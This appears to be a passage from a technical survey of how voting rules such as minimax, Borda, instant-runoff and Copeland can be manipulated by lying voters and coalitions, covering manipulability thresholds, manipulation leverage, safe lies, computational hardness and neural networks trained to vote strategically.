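For the fixed-default rule with three candidates, let d be the default, w and e the other two, and n the number of voters, which is large and odd. A voter who wants to replace d with w, or w with d, already reports her true preference between these two, so she has to change the result between w and e. She can do this alone only if the margin between w and e is one vote, which happens with probability about 1.6/√n.

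For the lie to work, d must also beat one of the other two candidates and lose to the other. If d beats both, d is the Condorcet winner and nobody can gain. If d loses to both, whichever of w and e beats the other is the Condorcet winner, and reversing that contest only replaces one Condorcet winner with another. When w and e are almost even, each of these three cases has probability one third.

A single voter can therefore manipulate the fixed-default rule in about 0.53/√n of profiles. That is 5% with 101 voters, 0.5% with 10,001 and 0.05% with a million. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, every tiebreaker that depends only on who beats whom gives the same figure, because in each cycle a voter can gain only by reversing the result between the two losing candidates. A group of B voters can manipulate about B times as many profiles as a single voter, as long as B is much smaller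 than √n.

Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proves that this pattern is general. When all rankings are equally likely, the probability that a coalition of at most B voters can gain is of the order of B/√n, up to a limit at about √n voters, for many common rules, including the Borda count and instant-runoff voting. An earlier result of Xia's gives a lower bound of this order for every Condorcet extension. Up to the limit, each additional liar raises the chance by roughly the same amount. In an electorate of a million, the limit is around a thousand people, or 0.1%.

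Manipulation is less often possible when it requires several close contests at once. To elect the candidate with the lowest score under the Borda count, a coalition has to make up her deficit against each of the m − 1 others, and the probability that it can is of order (B/√n)^(m−1).

The square root comes from assuming that the contests are even on average. If voters lean towards one candidate, her margins grow in proportion to n instead. Xia shows that the chance of a successful lie can then stay exponentially small until the coalition makes up a fixed fraction of the electorate.

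### Coalitions of any size

In a large electorate with equally likely rankings, about half of the voters prefer any given candidate to the winner, which is far more than √n. If all of them can coordinate, manipulation is almost always possible under many rules. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) summarises a 1996 result by Kim and Roush that, as the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can gain by lying tends to 1 under minimax and under every rule that awards points by position on the ballot, except the veto rule.

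Minimax, which elects the candidate with the smallest worst defeat, shows why. Let w be the honest winner and d any other candidate. About half of the voters prefer d to w. Suppose they all rank d first and w last. Then, for any third candidate e, only the voters who honestly rank w above both d and e still rank w above e, and they are about a third of the electorate. So w loses to e by about two to one, while d loses to w narrowly, if at all, and minimax elects d.

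Green-Armytage simulated elections with three candidates and every ranking equally likely. In 36% of elections with nine voters, 68% with 29 and 95% with 99, voters could manipulate minimax by all casting the same false ballot.

With three candidates, the share of manipulable profiles under the fixed-default rule tends to about 70% rather than 100%. Nobody can gain when the default d is the Condorcet winner, which has a probability of about 30%. If another candidate is the Condorcet winner, the supporters of d can create a cycle by the same kind of burying. If there is no Condorcet winner, some majority can gain.

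### A threshold for each rule

When all rankings are equally likely, all candidates are equally strong, but real electorates usually favour somebody. Durand's 2026 comparison uses the *Perturbed Culture* model from the previous section, in which each voter adopts a favoured ranking with probability θ. Here that ranking is a > b > c > …, so a is the leading candidate.

Durand proves that nearly every standard rule has a sharp threshold for θ. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can gain by lying tends to 1 if θ is below the threshold and to 0 if θ is above it. This is because the share of voters with each ranking approaches its expected value, so whether a lie works depends on comparing a few fixed numbers. The convergence is exponentially fast, so the threshold is a good guide for electorates of ordinary size.

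The Condorcet extensions fall into families with equal thresholds.

- The *minimax family* also contains *ranked pairs*, which accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle, and the *Schulze rule*, which compares two candidates by the strongest chain of majorities leading from each to the other. *Young's rule* belongs here too. It elects the candidate whom we can make the Condorcet winner by removing the fewest voters.
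- The *Baldwin family* consists of *Baldwin's rule*, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the lowest Borda score, *Nanson's rule*, which drops everyone below the average score, *Kemeny's rule*, which finds the ranking that disagrees least with the voters over pairs of candidates and elects its top candidate, and *Dodgson's rule*, which elects the candidate who becomes the Condorcet winner after the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots.
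- The *Black family* consists of Black's rule, Copeland's rule and *Slater's rule*, which finds the ranking that reverses the fewest majorities and elects its top candidate.

Below are the thresholds for θ:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | Limit for many candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting, with or without a Condorcet check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax family | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
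| Baldwin family | 14.3% | 20% | 25% |
| Black family | 25% (Black's rule) | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | 0 | 9.1% | 20% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Veto | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Durand also finds the thresholds of three other rules. With five candidates, the threshold is 28.6% for *Coombs' rule*, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the most last places. It is 37.5% for *Bucklin's rule*, which counts first places, then adds second places and so on until a candidate has a majority. It is 60% for the *Kim–Roush rule*, which drops every candidate with more last places than average.

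### Pair-safe and set-safe winners

Minimax is safe from manipulation if, for every two rivals d and e, more voters rank the Condorcet winner above both d and e than prefer d to her. Durand calls such a candidate a *pair-safe Condorcet winner* and shows that ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and Young's rule are also safe from manipulation when there is one.

The threshold for the minimax family is one seventh. In a large electorate, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3 of voters ranks a above any two given rivals, while (1 − θ)/2 prefer b to a, and the first share is larger exactly when θ exceeds one seventh. The number of candidates does not matter, because burying a under more rivals does not worsen her worst defeat.

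It does matter under the Baldwin family. A Borda score adds up a candidate's votes in all her pairwise contests, so voters who misreport their rankings can damage her in several contests at once. The leading candidate needs to be a *set-safe Condorcet winner*, meaning that for each rival d, her surplus over d is larger than the total deficits that d's supporters can cause her against the other candidates by ranking her last. Surpluses and deficits are measured from half of the votes.

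A profile that Durand constructs with 19 voters shows the difference:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | A > B > C > D |
| 6 | B > A > C > D |
| 5 | C > A > B > D |
| 6 | D > A > B > C |

Candidate A is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the six voters who rank B first report B > C > D > A. Then A still beats B by 13 to 6, but she gets eight votes against C and seven against D. Minimax still elects A, since her worst result of seven votes is better than B's six. Under Nanson's rule, A now has 28 Borda points and the average is 28.5, so she drops out together with D. B then beats C by 14 to 5. A is pair-safe but not set-safe, because her surplus of 3.5 votes over B is smaller than the combined deficits of 1.5 and 2.5 that B's supporters can cause against C and D.

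In the model with a favoured ranking, a has a surplus of θ/2 over b, and b's supporters can leave a with a deficit of (1 − 4θ)/6 against each of the m − 2 other candidates. Setting the surplus equal to the sum of the deficits gives a threshold of θ = (m − 2)/(4m − 5), which rises towards one quarter as m grows. Dodgson's rule has the same threshold, although a set-safe winner does not always protect it from manipulation.

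The Black family needs a resistant Condorcet winner. Since she protects every Condorcet extension, none can have a higher threshold than this family.

### A tiebreaker for Copeland's rule

In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate has one win under Copeland's rule, so the tiebreaker alone picks the winner. Depending on the tiebreaker, the rule's threshold can be any value from zero to one quarter, inclusive.

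With four candidates, suppose θ is below one quarter and everyone who prefers b to a reports b > c > d > a. Then a beats only b, b beats c and d, c beats d and a, and d beats a. So b and c tie with two wins each. If the tiebreaker favours b, the lie works, and the threshold is one quarter.

Now suppose the tiebreaker elects a whenever she is among the tied candidates and otherwise prefers someone whom a does not beat. In the tie between b and c, this tiebreaker elects c, so the lie fails. Durand suggests reading a as the status quo, which the organisers want either to keep or to replace with something that a majority prefers to it.

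With an odd number of voters, every other lie in favour of b fails too. The four candidates share six wins, and b has at most two because she still loses to a. If a has two or more, she wins or ties with b, and the tiebreaker keeps b from winning. If a has only her win over b, then c and d both beat a and share at least three wins, so one of them has at least two and goes ahead of b. The same argument applies to any other rival of a, and the threshold is zero.

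When the number of voters is even, two candidates can tie, so the supporters of b can arrange their ballots to make c and d tie. If a tie counts as half a win, c and d have one and a half wins each, and b wins with two, without using the tiebreaker. Under this scoring, below one quarter, lying almost always succeeds in large even electorates and almost never in large odd ones, so the rule has no single threshold. The choice of tiebreaker alone moves the threshold from one quarter to zero only in the version of Copeland's rule that counts a tie as a full win for both candidates.

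### Elimination as the tiebreaker

Instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero, so in this model even a slight lean towards one candidate protects a large electorate from manipulation. Durand explains this in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* using the *super Condorcet winner*, a candidate who gets more than the average number of first places when voters' rankings are restricted to any group of candidates that includes her. For groups of two, this means that she beats each rival head-to-head.

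No coalition can gain when there is such a candidate c. Suppose a coalition lies to elect b, and consider any round in which both b and c remain. Its members prefer b to c, so their honest ballots would not count for c in that round, and lying cannot lower her total. She still has more first places than the average, so she cannot be last. Therefore c never drops out before b, and b cannot win.

In the model with a favoured ranking, candidate a has an expected share of θ + (1 − θ)/k of the first places in any group of k candidates containing a. This is more than 1/k for every positive θ.

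When θ is zero, a super Condorcet winner may or may not exist. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that in large electorates with equally likely rankings, coalitions can almost always manipulate instant-runoff voting if there is none. To remove c, some of the liars first make sure that the right candidates drop out early, and the rest then spread their votes evenly over the remaining rivals until all of them are ahead of c. The share of manipulable profiles therefore tends to the probability that no super Condorcet winner exists. With three candidates, the method that gave 8.8% for cycles gives

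1 − 3 × [1/8 + (arcsin(1/3) + 2 arcsin(1/√2))/(4π)] ≈ 16.9%.

The limit of the manipulable share stays below 100% for any number of candidates. A single runoff between the top two is the same rule when there are three candidates, but with four, De Panafieu and colleagues prove that its manipulable share tends to 100%. Supporters of a can give most of their first places to a and the rest to a weak candidate b, so that both reach the runoff and a wins it.

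A super Condorcet winner also protects the Condorcet versions of instant-runoff voting. Green-Armytage compares four of them:

- *Benham's rule* drops the candidate with the fewest first places until one of those left beats all the others.
- *Smith-AV* deletes everyone outside the Smith set and then holds an instant runoff.
- *Woodall's rule* holds an instant runoff among all candidates and elects the member of the Smith set who lasts longest.
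- *Tideman's rule* alternates between deleting everyone outside the Smith set and dropping the candidate with the fewest first places.

The four rules usually agree, but not always. If six voters rank D > A > B > C, five rank B > C > A > D and four rank C > A > B > D, then A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D. Benham's and Woodall's rules elect B, while the other two delete D at the start and elect A.

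The following table shows the share of simulated elections with 99 voters and four candidates that were manipulable. The rows that list dimensions use random maps of political opinion like the one described earlier.

| How voters get their rankings | Benham and Woodall | Instant-runoff voting | Minimax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rankings equally likely | 18% | 24% | 99% |
| One dimension | 33% | 33% | 35% |
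| Two dimensions | 10% | 12% | 36% |
| Four dimensions | 3% | 4% | 32% |

These figures are lower bounds, because Green-Armytage considers only coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot. Allowing members to cast different ballots can raise them considerably for an elimination rule. With three candidates and equally likely rankings, the simulated figure for instant-runoff voting is 12%, compared with the limit of 17% for coalitions that may split their votes.

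The elimination rules lose nearly all of their advantage when voters and candidates lie on a line. The Condorcet winner is then often a centrist with few first-place votes, like Purple between Red and Blue, who is eliminated early once a cycle has formed. If an electorate's politics runs from left to right, falling back on instant-runoff voting makes little difference.

The threshold also depends on the details of the elimination count. *Viennot's rule* takes the two candidates with the fewest first places and eliminates the one who loses the contest between them. It elects Condorcet winners, but its threshold is one seventh instead of zero. When three candidates remain, supporters of b can all rank b first and a last. This puts a in the bottom two with c, and a is eliminated because the false ballots also make a lose to c.

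All of these hybrids share a defect with instant-runoff voting, in that voters can sometimes get their favourite elected by ranking her lower. Suppose seven voters rank A > B > C, ten rank B > C > A and six rank C > A > B. The ballots form a cycle, C drops out, and A beats B. If two of the ten who prefer B report C > B > A instead, A drops out and B wins.

### Films and elections

Durand tests the thresholds on two collections of real preferences. One has 11,215 profiles based on Netflix ratings, with 1,000 to 91,880 voters each. The other has 10,044 profiles based on FairVote's data from 162 political elections, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. FairVote is an American organisation. For both collections, Durand made several slightly altered copies of each original profile. All profiles have 3 to 11 candidates. Many ballots in the political data rank only some of the candidates, and Durand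 completed them at random.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profiles with a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| Profiles with a super Condorcet winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Profiles where coalitions can manipulate instant-runoff voting | 4.13% | 3.70% |

Almost every profile has a Condorcet winner, so cycles among honest voters explain very little of the manipulation that remains. A super Condorcet winner accounts for 98% of the profiles where instant-runoff voting is safe from manipulation in the Netflix data, and more than 99% in the political data.

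The families of rules that Durand derived from the model also appear in the data. With five or more candidates, the share of manipulable profiles differs by less than half a percentage point among the rules in the minimax family, and likewise among those in the Baldwin family, apart from some uncertainty about Dodgson's rule. The shares are much lower in the political data than in the Netflix data, but the order of the rules is nearly the same. For the minimax family, the share is close to the share of profiles without a pair-safe winner.

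The number of candidates also has the predicted effect in the Netflix data. With three candidates, plurality and the minimax and Baldwin families have nearly equal shares of manipulable elections. As the number grows, the minimax family does best, followed by the Baldwin family, and plurality becomes worse than Black's rule. A runoff between the top two starts out better than minimax but becomes worse at seven or eight candidates, whereas the model predicts this change at nine. Instant-runoff voting stays below 12% at every number of candidates.

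The model is less accurate for rules that depend on lower places on the ballot. Coombs' rule is more manipulable than predicted, and the Kim–Roush and veto rules have almost equal shares, which the thresholds do not explain. Durand suspects that the model causes this because it gives more last places only to the last candidate in the favoured ranking, while a gets no fewer than the candidates in the middle.

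These shares count a profile as manipulable even if the lie would need thousands of well-informed voters.

### Changing the status quo only by agreement

The rules with the fewest manipulable profiles look very different from Condorcet's. In 2007 Stefan Maus, Hans Peters and Ton Storcken studied rules that are onto, treat all voters alike and depend only on first choices. They found that, with enough voters, the rules with the fewest profiles at which a single voter can gain by misreporting are those that elect a fixed status quo d unless all voters rank the same other candidate first.

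A single voter can manipulate such a rule only if all the others rank some x first, and she ranks x above d but puts a third candidate on top. She can then elect x by joining the others. With m candidates and n ≥ 3 voters, this describes a share of

n(m − 1)(m − 2) / (2m^n)

of the profiles. For three voters and three candidates it comes to 24 profiles out of 216, the same as for every Condorcet extension. With five voters it is 160 out of 7,776, or 2%, and with seven it is 0.3%.

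Coalitions also have few opportunities to manipulate. They can gain only if every voter prefers some candidate x to d and the voters do not all rank the same candidate first. With seven voters and three candidates, these conditions hold at 1.4% of profiles, compared with 11.4% for the least manipulable Condorcet extension. The bound on Condorcet extensions does not apply because a majority cannot force the election of its candidate under this rule.

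One voter can therefore keep the status quo against everybody else. If 100 of 101 voters rank x first and the last voter ranks d first, d wins. It also wins if all 101 rank d last but 51 rank x first and 50 rank y first. A coalition could improve on that result only if all 101 voters ranked the same candidate first, so at least one of the two camps would have to stop ranking its favorite first.

The rule has few manipulable profiles because the ballots hardly ever affect who wins. With three candidates, n voters, and equally likely rankings, the chance that anyone other than d wins is 2/3^n. With 20 voters, that is less than one in a billion.

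## How much a single voter gains by lying

Berker and colleagues use votes to measure how much a successful lie achieves, which a count of manipulable profiles does not show. Instead of lying, a voter could bring neighbours who share her ranking to the polls or, in a company, buy more shares. The *manipulation leverage* of a rule is the number of extra honest copies of her ballot that she needs, in the worst case, to do at least as well as with her best lie.

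Utilities would be hard to use here because a ranking does not show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Getting her third choice instead of her fourth may matter a lot to her or hardly at all.

### Counting honest copies

A resolute rule is *k-augmentation strategyproof* if, in every profile of n voters, no voter prefers the result of submitting a false ballot to the result of voting honestly after k more voters with her ranking join the electorate. For k = 0, this is ordinary strategyproofness. The rule's leverage is the smallest k such that the condition holds for k and every larger number, or infinity if there is no such k.

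The definition includes larger numbers of honest ballots because adding them can give the voter a worse result. Berker and colleagues give an instant-runoff election with 27 voters and five candidates in which one voter can get her third choice by lying. If she instead casts two to six copies of her honest ballot, she gets her second choice. With eight to 18 copies she gets her last choice, and with 20 or more she gets her favourite.

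Many voting rules can return tied winners. Berker and colleagues break ties with a ranking of the candidates fixed in advance, and they measure a rule's leverage under the worst such ranking. If the rule treats all candidates alike before the tiebreak, every ranking gives the same leverage.

Their main example has four candidates. Here it is with 13 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
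| 1 (the liar) | a > b > c > d |
| 1 | d > a > b > c |
| 3 | b > c > d > a |
| 3 | c > d > a > b |
| 5 | d > c > b > a |

Under the Borda count, d wins with 27 points to c's 26. Under instant-runoff voting, a and then c drop out, and d beats b by nine votes to four. If the first voter reports c > a > b > d, c wins under both rules, with 28 points under Borda and by seven votes to six in the last round of instant-runoff voting.

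Under the Borda count, two honest copies have the same effect, since each adds one point to c and none to d. Under instant-runoff voting, honest copies give a more first-place votes but give c none. If ties go against her, c drops out early and d keeps winning until she has 12 copies, at which point 13 of the 25 ballots rank a first and a wins.

### The leverage of Condorcet extensions

No Condorcet extension has a leverage above n − 1. If n − 1 copies of a voter's ballot are added to the original n ballots, her ranking is on n of the 2n − 1 ballots, so her favourite wins and she could not do better by lying.

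The fixed-default rule reaches this limit when the number of voters is odd. Suppose c is the default and 101 voters have these rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (the liar) | a > b > c |
| 50 | b > c > a |
| 50 | c > a > b |

Candidate a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 51 to 50, and c beats a by 100 to 1. No candidate beats both others, so c wins as the default. The first voter's true ranking is a, b, c. If she ranks b first instead, b has 51 first places and wins. Adding voters who share her true ranking cannot elect b, because each one adds to a's lead over b. It would take 100 of them to elect a, since with 99 a only ties with c and the default still wins.

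Berker and colleagues use a similar profile to prove a lower bound of n − 2 for every rule that depends only on who beats whom and treats all candidates alike before the tiebreak. The three candidates in the cycle are interchangeable under such a rule, so if it returns any of them, it returns all three. A fixed order with c on top then elects c. The bound applies to Copeland's rule and the Smith set with a fixed order.

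A tiebreaker based on scores may do no better. Suppose the rule is *Black's rule* and every ballot in the example has an added candidate e directly below c. Candidate c then has 251 Borda points and b has 152, so the lie would achieve nothing under the plain Borda count. Under Black's rule, the lie makes b the Condorcet winner, so b wins regardless of the scores. If ties go to c, the voter again needs 100 copies. With four or more candidates and an odd number n of voters, the leverage of Black's rule is exactly n − 1.

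*Minimax* does somewhat better, at about (m − 2)n/(m − 1) for m ≥ 4 candidates. In the worst case, the voter's favourite is last on almost every other ballot, and the remaining candidates form a cycle with nearly equal majorities. A lie can give her second choice a slight edge in the cycle. Extra copies of her honest ballot strengthen several of the majorities equally, so they do not help until there are enough of them for her favourite to win.

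For an odd number of voters, no Condorcet extension that treats all voters alike has a leverage below (n − 1)/2. To see this for n = 101, start with 150 voters, 50 for each of the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, with any other candidates below. Whoever wins, at least one of the three groups gets neither its first nor its second choice. Suppose it is the first group, and remove 49 of its members, which leaves 101 voters. The remaining member can now report b > c > a and elect b, her second choice, with 51 first places. If she instead votes honestly and 49 copies of her ballot are added, the original election is restored, and she likes its winner less than b. So 49 copies are not enough to match what she gains by lying.

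With three voters, nobody has to be removed, and the argument is the same as the earlier proof that a voter can gain by breaking a cycle. The argument does not cover rules that let a chair settle cycles, because those rules treat voters differently. For an even number of voters, Berker and colleagues prove a weaker bound of about n/3, using a lie that creates a cycle.

The following table gives the leverage of several rules with 101 voters and four candidates:

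| Rule | Honest copies needed in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| Borda count | 2 |
| Plurality | 50 |
| Any Condorcet extension that treats voters alike | at least 50 |
| Minimax | 67 to 69 |
| Fixed default, Black's rule, instant-runoff voting | 100 |
| Veto | no number is enough |

Under the veto rule, suppose every voter ranks a first and b second, and ties go to b. No one ranks a or b last, so they tie and b wins. One voter can elect a by moving b to last place, but adding more voters with the same honest ballot would not break the tie.

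The Borda count has a leverage of m − 2, regardless of the number of voters. If a voter prefers x to y, their honest ballot gives x at least one point more than y. No ballot can give x more than m − 1 points more than y, so lying can increase x's margin over y by at most m − 2 points. Each added copy of the honest ballot increases that margin by at least one point, so m − 2 copies help x against y at least as much as any lie.

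This independence from the number of voters matters if everyone can choose between lying and gathering support. Suppose three voters form a cycle, and anyone who votes honestly gets k extra copies of her ballot. If all three are honest, each ranking has k + 1 ballots, and under any resolute rule one voter gets her third choice or worse. If she instead gives up her copies and casts the same ballot as the voter whose favourite is her second choice, that ranking has k + 2 ballots and the only other ranking has k + 1. Any Condorcet extension that treats voters alike then elects her second choice, however large k is. Under the Borda count, m − 2 extra copies make honesty a dominant action for everyone.

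### No rule can guarantee less than Borda

The November 2026 version of the paper proves that the Borda count is the best possible rule in this respect:

> If a rule treats all voters alike, is onto, and has leverage at most K for every number of voters, then K ≥ m − 2.

For rules that treat voters alike, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a voter sometimes prefers lying to casting a single honest ballot. Under the new theorem, she sometimes prefers lying even to casting her honest ballot plus m − 3 extra copies of it, so the two statements coincide when there are three candidates. The new theorem also requires the rule to be onto, because a rule that runs a Borda count among three fixed candidates and ignores the rest has a leverage of 1 however many candidates stand.

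The bound does not hold for every number of voters. With five voters and ten candidates, plurality has a leverage of 2, below m − 2 = 8. The theorem leaves open whether some rule's leverage could grow more slowly than the number of voters n, for example like √n.

Berker and colleagues found the proof through repeated exchanges with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, and then rewrote it. The proof first uses the assumption about K to show that replacing one ballot by λ = K + 1 ballots with ranking r never makes the result worse for a voter with ranking r. It then extends the rule to profiles in which rankings have fractional weights.

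The next step uses *cyclic profiles*, in which all ballots list the candidates in the same circular order and differ only in where they start. With three candidates, the possible shares of voters casting each of the three rankings form a triangle, and at each corner all voters cast the same ranking. The assumption implies that a candidate can win only if at least a certain positive share of voters rank her first, so she never wins on the side of the triangle where no one does.

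We can now apply *Sperner's lemma*, a result in combinatorics. If we divide the triangle into small triangles and label every corner with the candidate who wins there, at least one small triangle has three different labels. Repeating this with smaller and smaller triangles leads to a point that has wins for all three candidates arbitrarily close to it. The same argument works with more candidates, and adding the other rankings gives a whole family of such points.

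Near these points, small changes in the ballots decide the winner. For each pair of candidates, the proof assigns every ranking a number that measures how strongly the ranking pushes the result from one candidate to the other. Under the Borda count, this number is the difference between the points the ranking gives the two candidates. The leverage bound implies that an honest ballot pushes at least 1/λ times as strongly as any other ballot.

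The pushes for neighbouring pairs round a circle of m candidates are m vectors in a space of m − 1 dimensions, so they are linearly dependent. Berker and colleagues show that, after scaling, they add up to zero for every ranking. A ranking that follows the circle from start to end pushes in the honest direction for m − 1 pairs, so the pair that closes the circle must cancel all of those pushes. If the closing pair is the one whose pushes vary least, this requires λ ≥ m − 1, so K ≥ m − 2. The Borda count meets this bound exactly, because its scores fall by one point at each of m − 1 steps and then rise by m − 1 points at the closing step.

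### Strong lies that seldom work

A voting rule that voters can manipulate less often may still have higher leverage. Instant-runoff voting, for example, is manipulable far less often than the Borda count, but can have leverage as high as n − 1. Berker and colleagues find no clear correlation between leverage and other measures of manipulability.

Leverage measures the worst case, and the lie worth 100 votes under the fixed-default rule depends on two majorities of 51 to 50. Leverage grows in proportion to the electorate, but such narrow majorities become rarer, so high leverage alone is a weak reason to reject a Condorcet rule for a large election. High leverage matters more in a committee, where close majorities are common. Berker and colleagues suggest averaging leverage over realistic electorates, which would account for both the size of the gain and how often it arises, but they have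 not yet done so.

Even with high leverage, a liar may gain little. In 2009 Campbell and Kelly measured gains by the number of places between the old and new winners in the liar's ranking. They concluded that a non-dictatorial rule can keep the largest gain small only if one voter has a great deal of power.

How much a voter can gain by lying also depends on whether they know the tiebreaker. The Smith set rule withstands manipulation by cautious voters who don't know how a tie will be settled, but its leverage is at least n − 2 once the organisers publish the tiebreaking order.

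### Extra copies for a group

In an appendix, Berker and colleagues extend the definition to coalitions by giving every member the same number of honest copies. The upper limit of n − 1 then no longer holds. For Copeland's rule with at least five candidates and an odd number of voters (13 or more), the group leverage is infinite.

Their example has two liars, whose true rankings are c > b > a > d > e and e > d > b > a > c. With honest ballots, a wins by beating c, d and e, although b beats a. If both liars rank b first, b beats every other candidate and wins, and both prefer b to a. Adding equal numbers of honest copies of the two ballots doesn't change the result, because the copies cancel out in every contest among these five candidates except b against a, which b already wins. The two voters have different favourites, so their copies never form a majority that ranks the same candidate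 first. A definition that allowed unequal numbers of copies might give a different answer.

### Lies that depend on how many others tell them

In a large election, a voter who considers lying usually has to hope that others with the same ranking will tell the same lie. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, call a lie *safe* if it never makes the result worse for her, however many of these voters join in while everyone else votes honestly.

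Lying can backfire if too many voters do it. In one of Slinko and White's examples, 94 voters use the Borda count, and A has 96 points, B 99 and C 87. Seventeen voters rank A > B > C. If four to eight of them move B to last place, A wins, but if ten or more do, C wins, their last choice. Lying can also backfire if too few voters do it. In an example with 41 voters and five candidates, ten voters can elect their second choice if at least eight of them lie, but they elect their last choice if only two to six do.

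Burying b was a safe lie for the 40 voters in the earlier election with 101 voters, but burying is not always safe under the fixed-default rule. Suppose the default is d:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | d > w > x > e |
| 41 | e > w > x > d |
| 20 | x > w > e > d |

With honest ballots, candidate w beats each of the others and wins. If the liars among d's 40 supporters all cast the same false ballot, they can elect d only by ranking x above e and e above w. With 10 to 30 liars, e beats w, w beats x and x beats e, so there is no Condorcet winner and the tiebreaker elects d. With 31 or more, x also beats w and becomes the Condorcet winner, which gives the liars their third choice instead of their second. They therefore need to know how many of the 40 will lie.

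Slinko and White prove that, even with this uncertainty, every onto, non-dictatorial rule for three or more candidates has a profile at which some voter has a safe lie. For example, voters whose last choice is winning can't do any worse by lying.

One step in the proof shows how an unsafe lie can lead to a safe one. Suppose a group of voters with the same ranking would do better if all of them switched to a false ballot than if only some did. Take a largest subgroup whose switch alone would give the group a worse result than if everyone switched, and consider the profile in which the members of that subgroup actually hold the false ranking. The remaining voters are now the only ones with the original ranking, and any number of them can improve the result by switching.

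### Finding the lie

Even a voter who knows all the other ballots has to work out which lie to tell. Under the fixed-default rule this is trivial if she wants anyone other than the default to win, because she can never do better than ranking that candidate first. For other rules, Conitzer and Walsh list finding a successful ballot as easy for one liar under minimax, Copeland's rule, the Borda count, Black's rule and the Schulze rule, and as NP-hard under instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs, Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule. With two liars, who may need different ballots that complement each other, the problem becomes NP-hard under all five easy rules except the Schulze rule.

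Under Copeland's rule with a fixed order for ties, a single voter can find a lie that helps them, if one exists, in polynomial time. Finding one becomes NP-hard if ties instead go to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score.

These results offer little protection against lying in practice. They concern the worst cases as the number of candidates grows, and with five candidates a voter can try all 120 ballots. For instant-runoff voting, Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm that searches for a successful lie by one voter, with a running time that grows like 1.62^m for m candidates. With ten candidates, 1.62^m is only about 125. In experiments, the algorithm often found a successful lie quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

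### Learning to lie from partial information

Limited information may be a more serious obstacle. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and one kind of information about the election, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first, the pairwise majorities, their margins, or only the winner under honest voting. It then chose a ranking to submit while everyone else voted honestly. Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates, and compared it with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

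The researchers tested eight rules on three kinds of random electorates. In two of these, with independent random utilities or with rankings scattered around a common one, large neural networks could gain by lying under every rule when they knew only which candidate beat which head to head. Knowing the exact margins helped little more, except under the Borda count and Black's rule. With six candidates, knowing only how many voters ranked each candidate first barely helped, except under plurality.

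The Borda count was highly manipulable, and so was Black's rule, which uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner. The most resistant rules overall were minimax and *Split Cycle*, which deletes the smallest majority in every cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

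These results reverse the ranking by leverage, which puts the Borda count first and minimax far behind. The networks' score is an average over random elections, and under minimax a single voter can gain nothing by lying in most of them, whereas leverage depends only on the worst profile. For a committee choosing a rule, the average is probably the better guide to how often members will be tempted to lie, although the networks show only what one strategic voter can do when everyone else votes honestly.

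An ideal manipulator gained more under instant-runoff voting than under minimax, but the networks learned to capture little of that gain. They did achieve 30 to 40% of the ideal gain when they knew only who would win under honest voting. With the same information under minimax and Split Cycle, they gained almost nothing or did worse than by voting honestly. NP-hardness again offered little protection under Nanson's rule, where the networks learned to profit in two of the three kinds of electorate.

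Holliday and colleagues break ties by a fair lottery, so their figures do not directly apply to a fixed tiebreaker. Ties matter a great deal in such small electorates. *Stable Voting*, a Condorcet extension that chooses among the Split Cycle winners, was barely manipulable with 11 voters. With ten voters, when two candidates can tie, a single voter had considerably more power to manipulate it.
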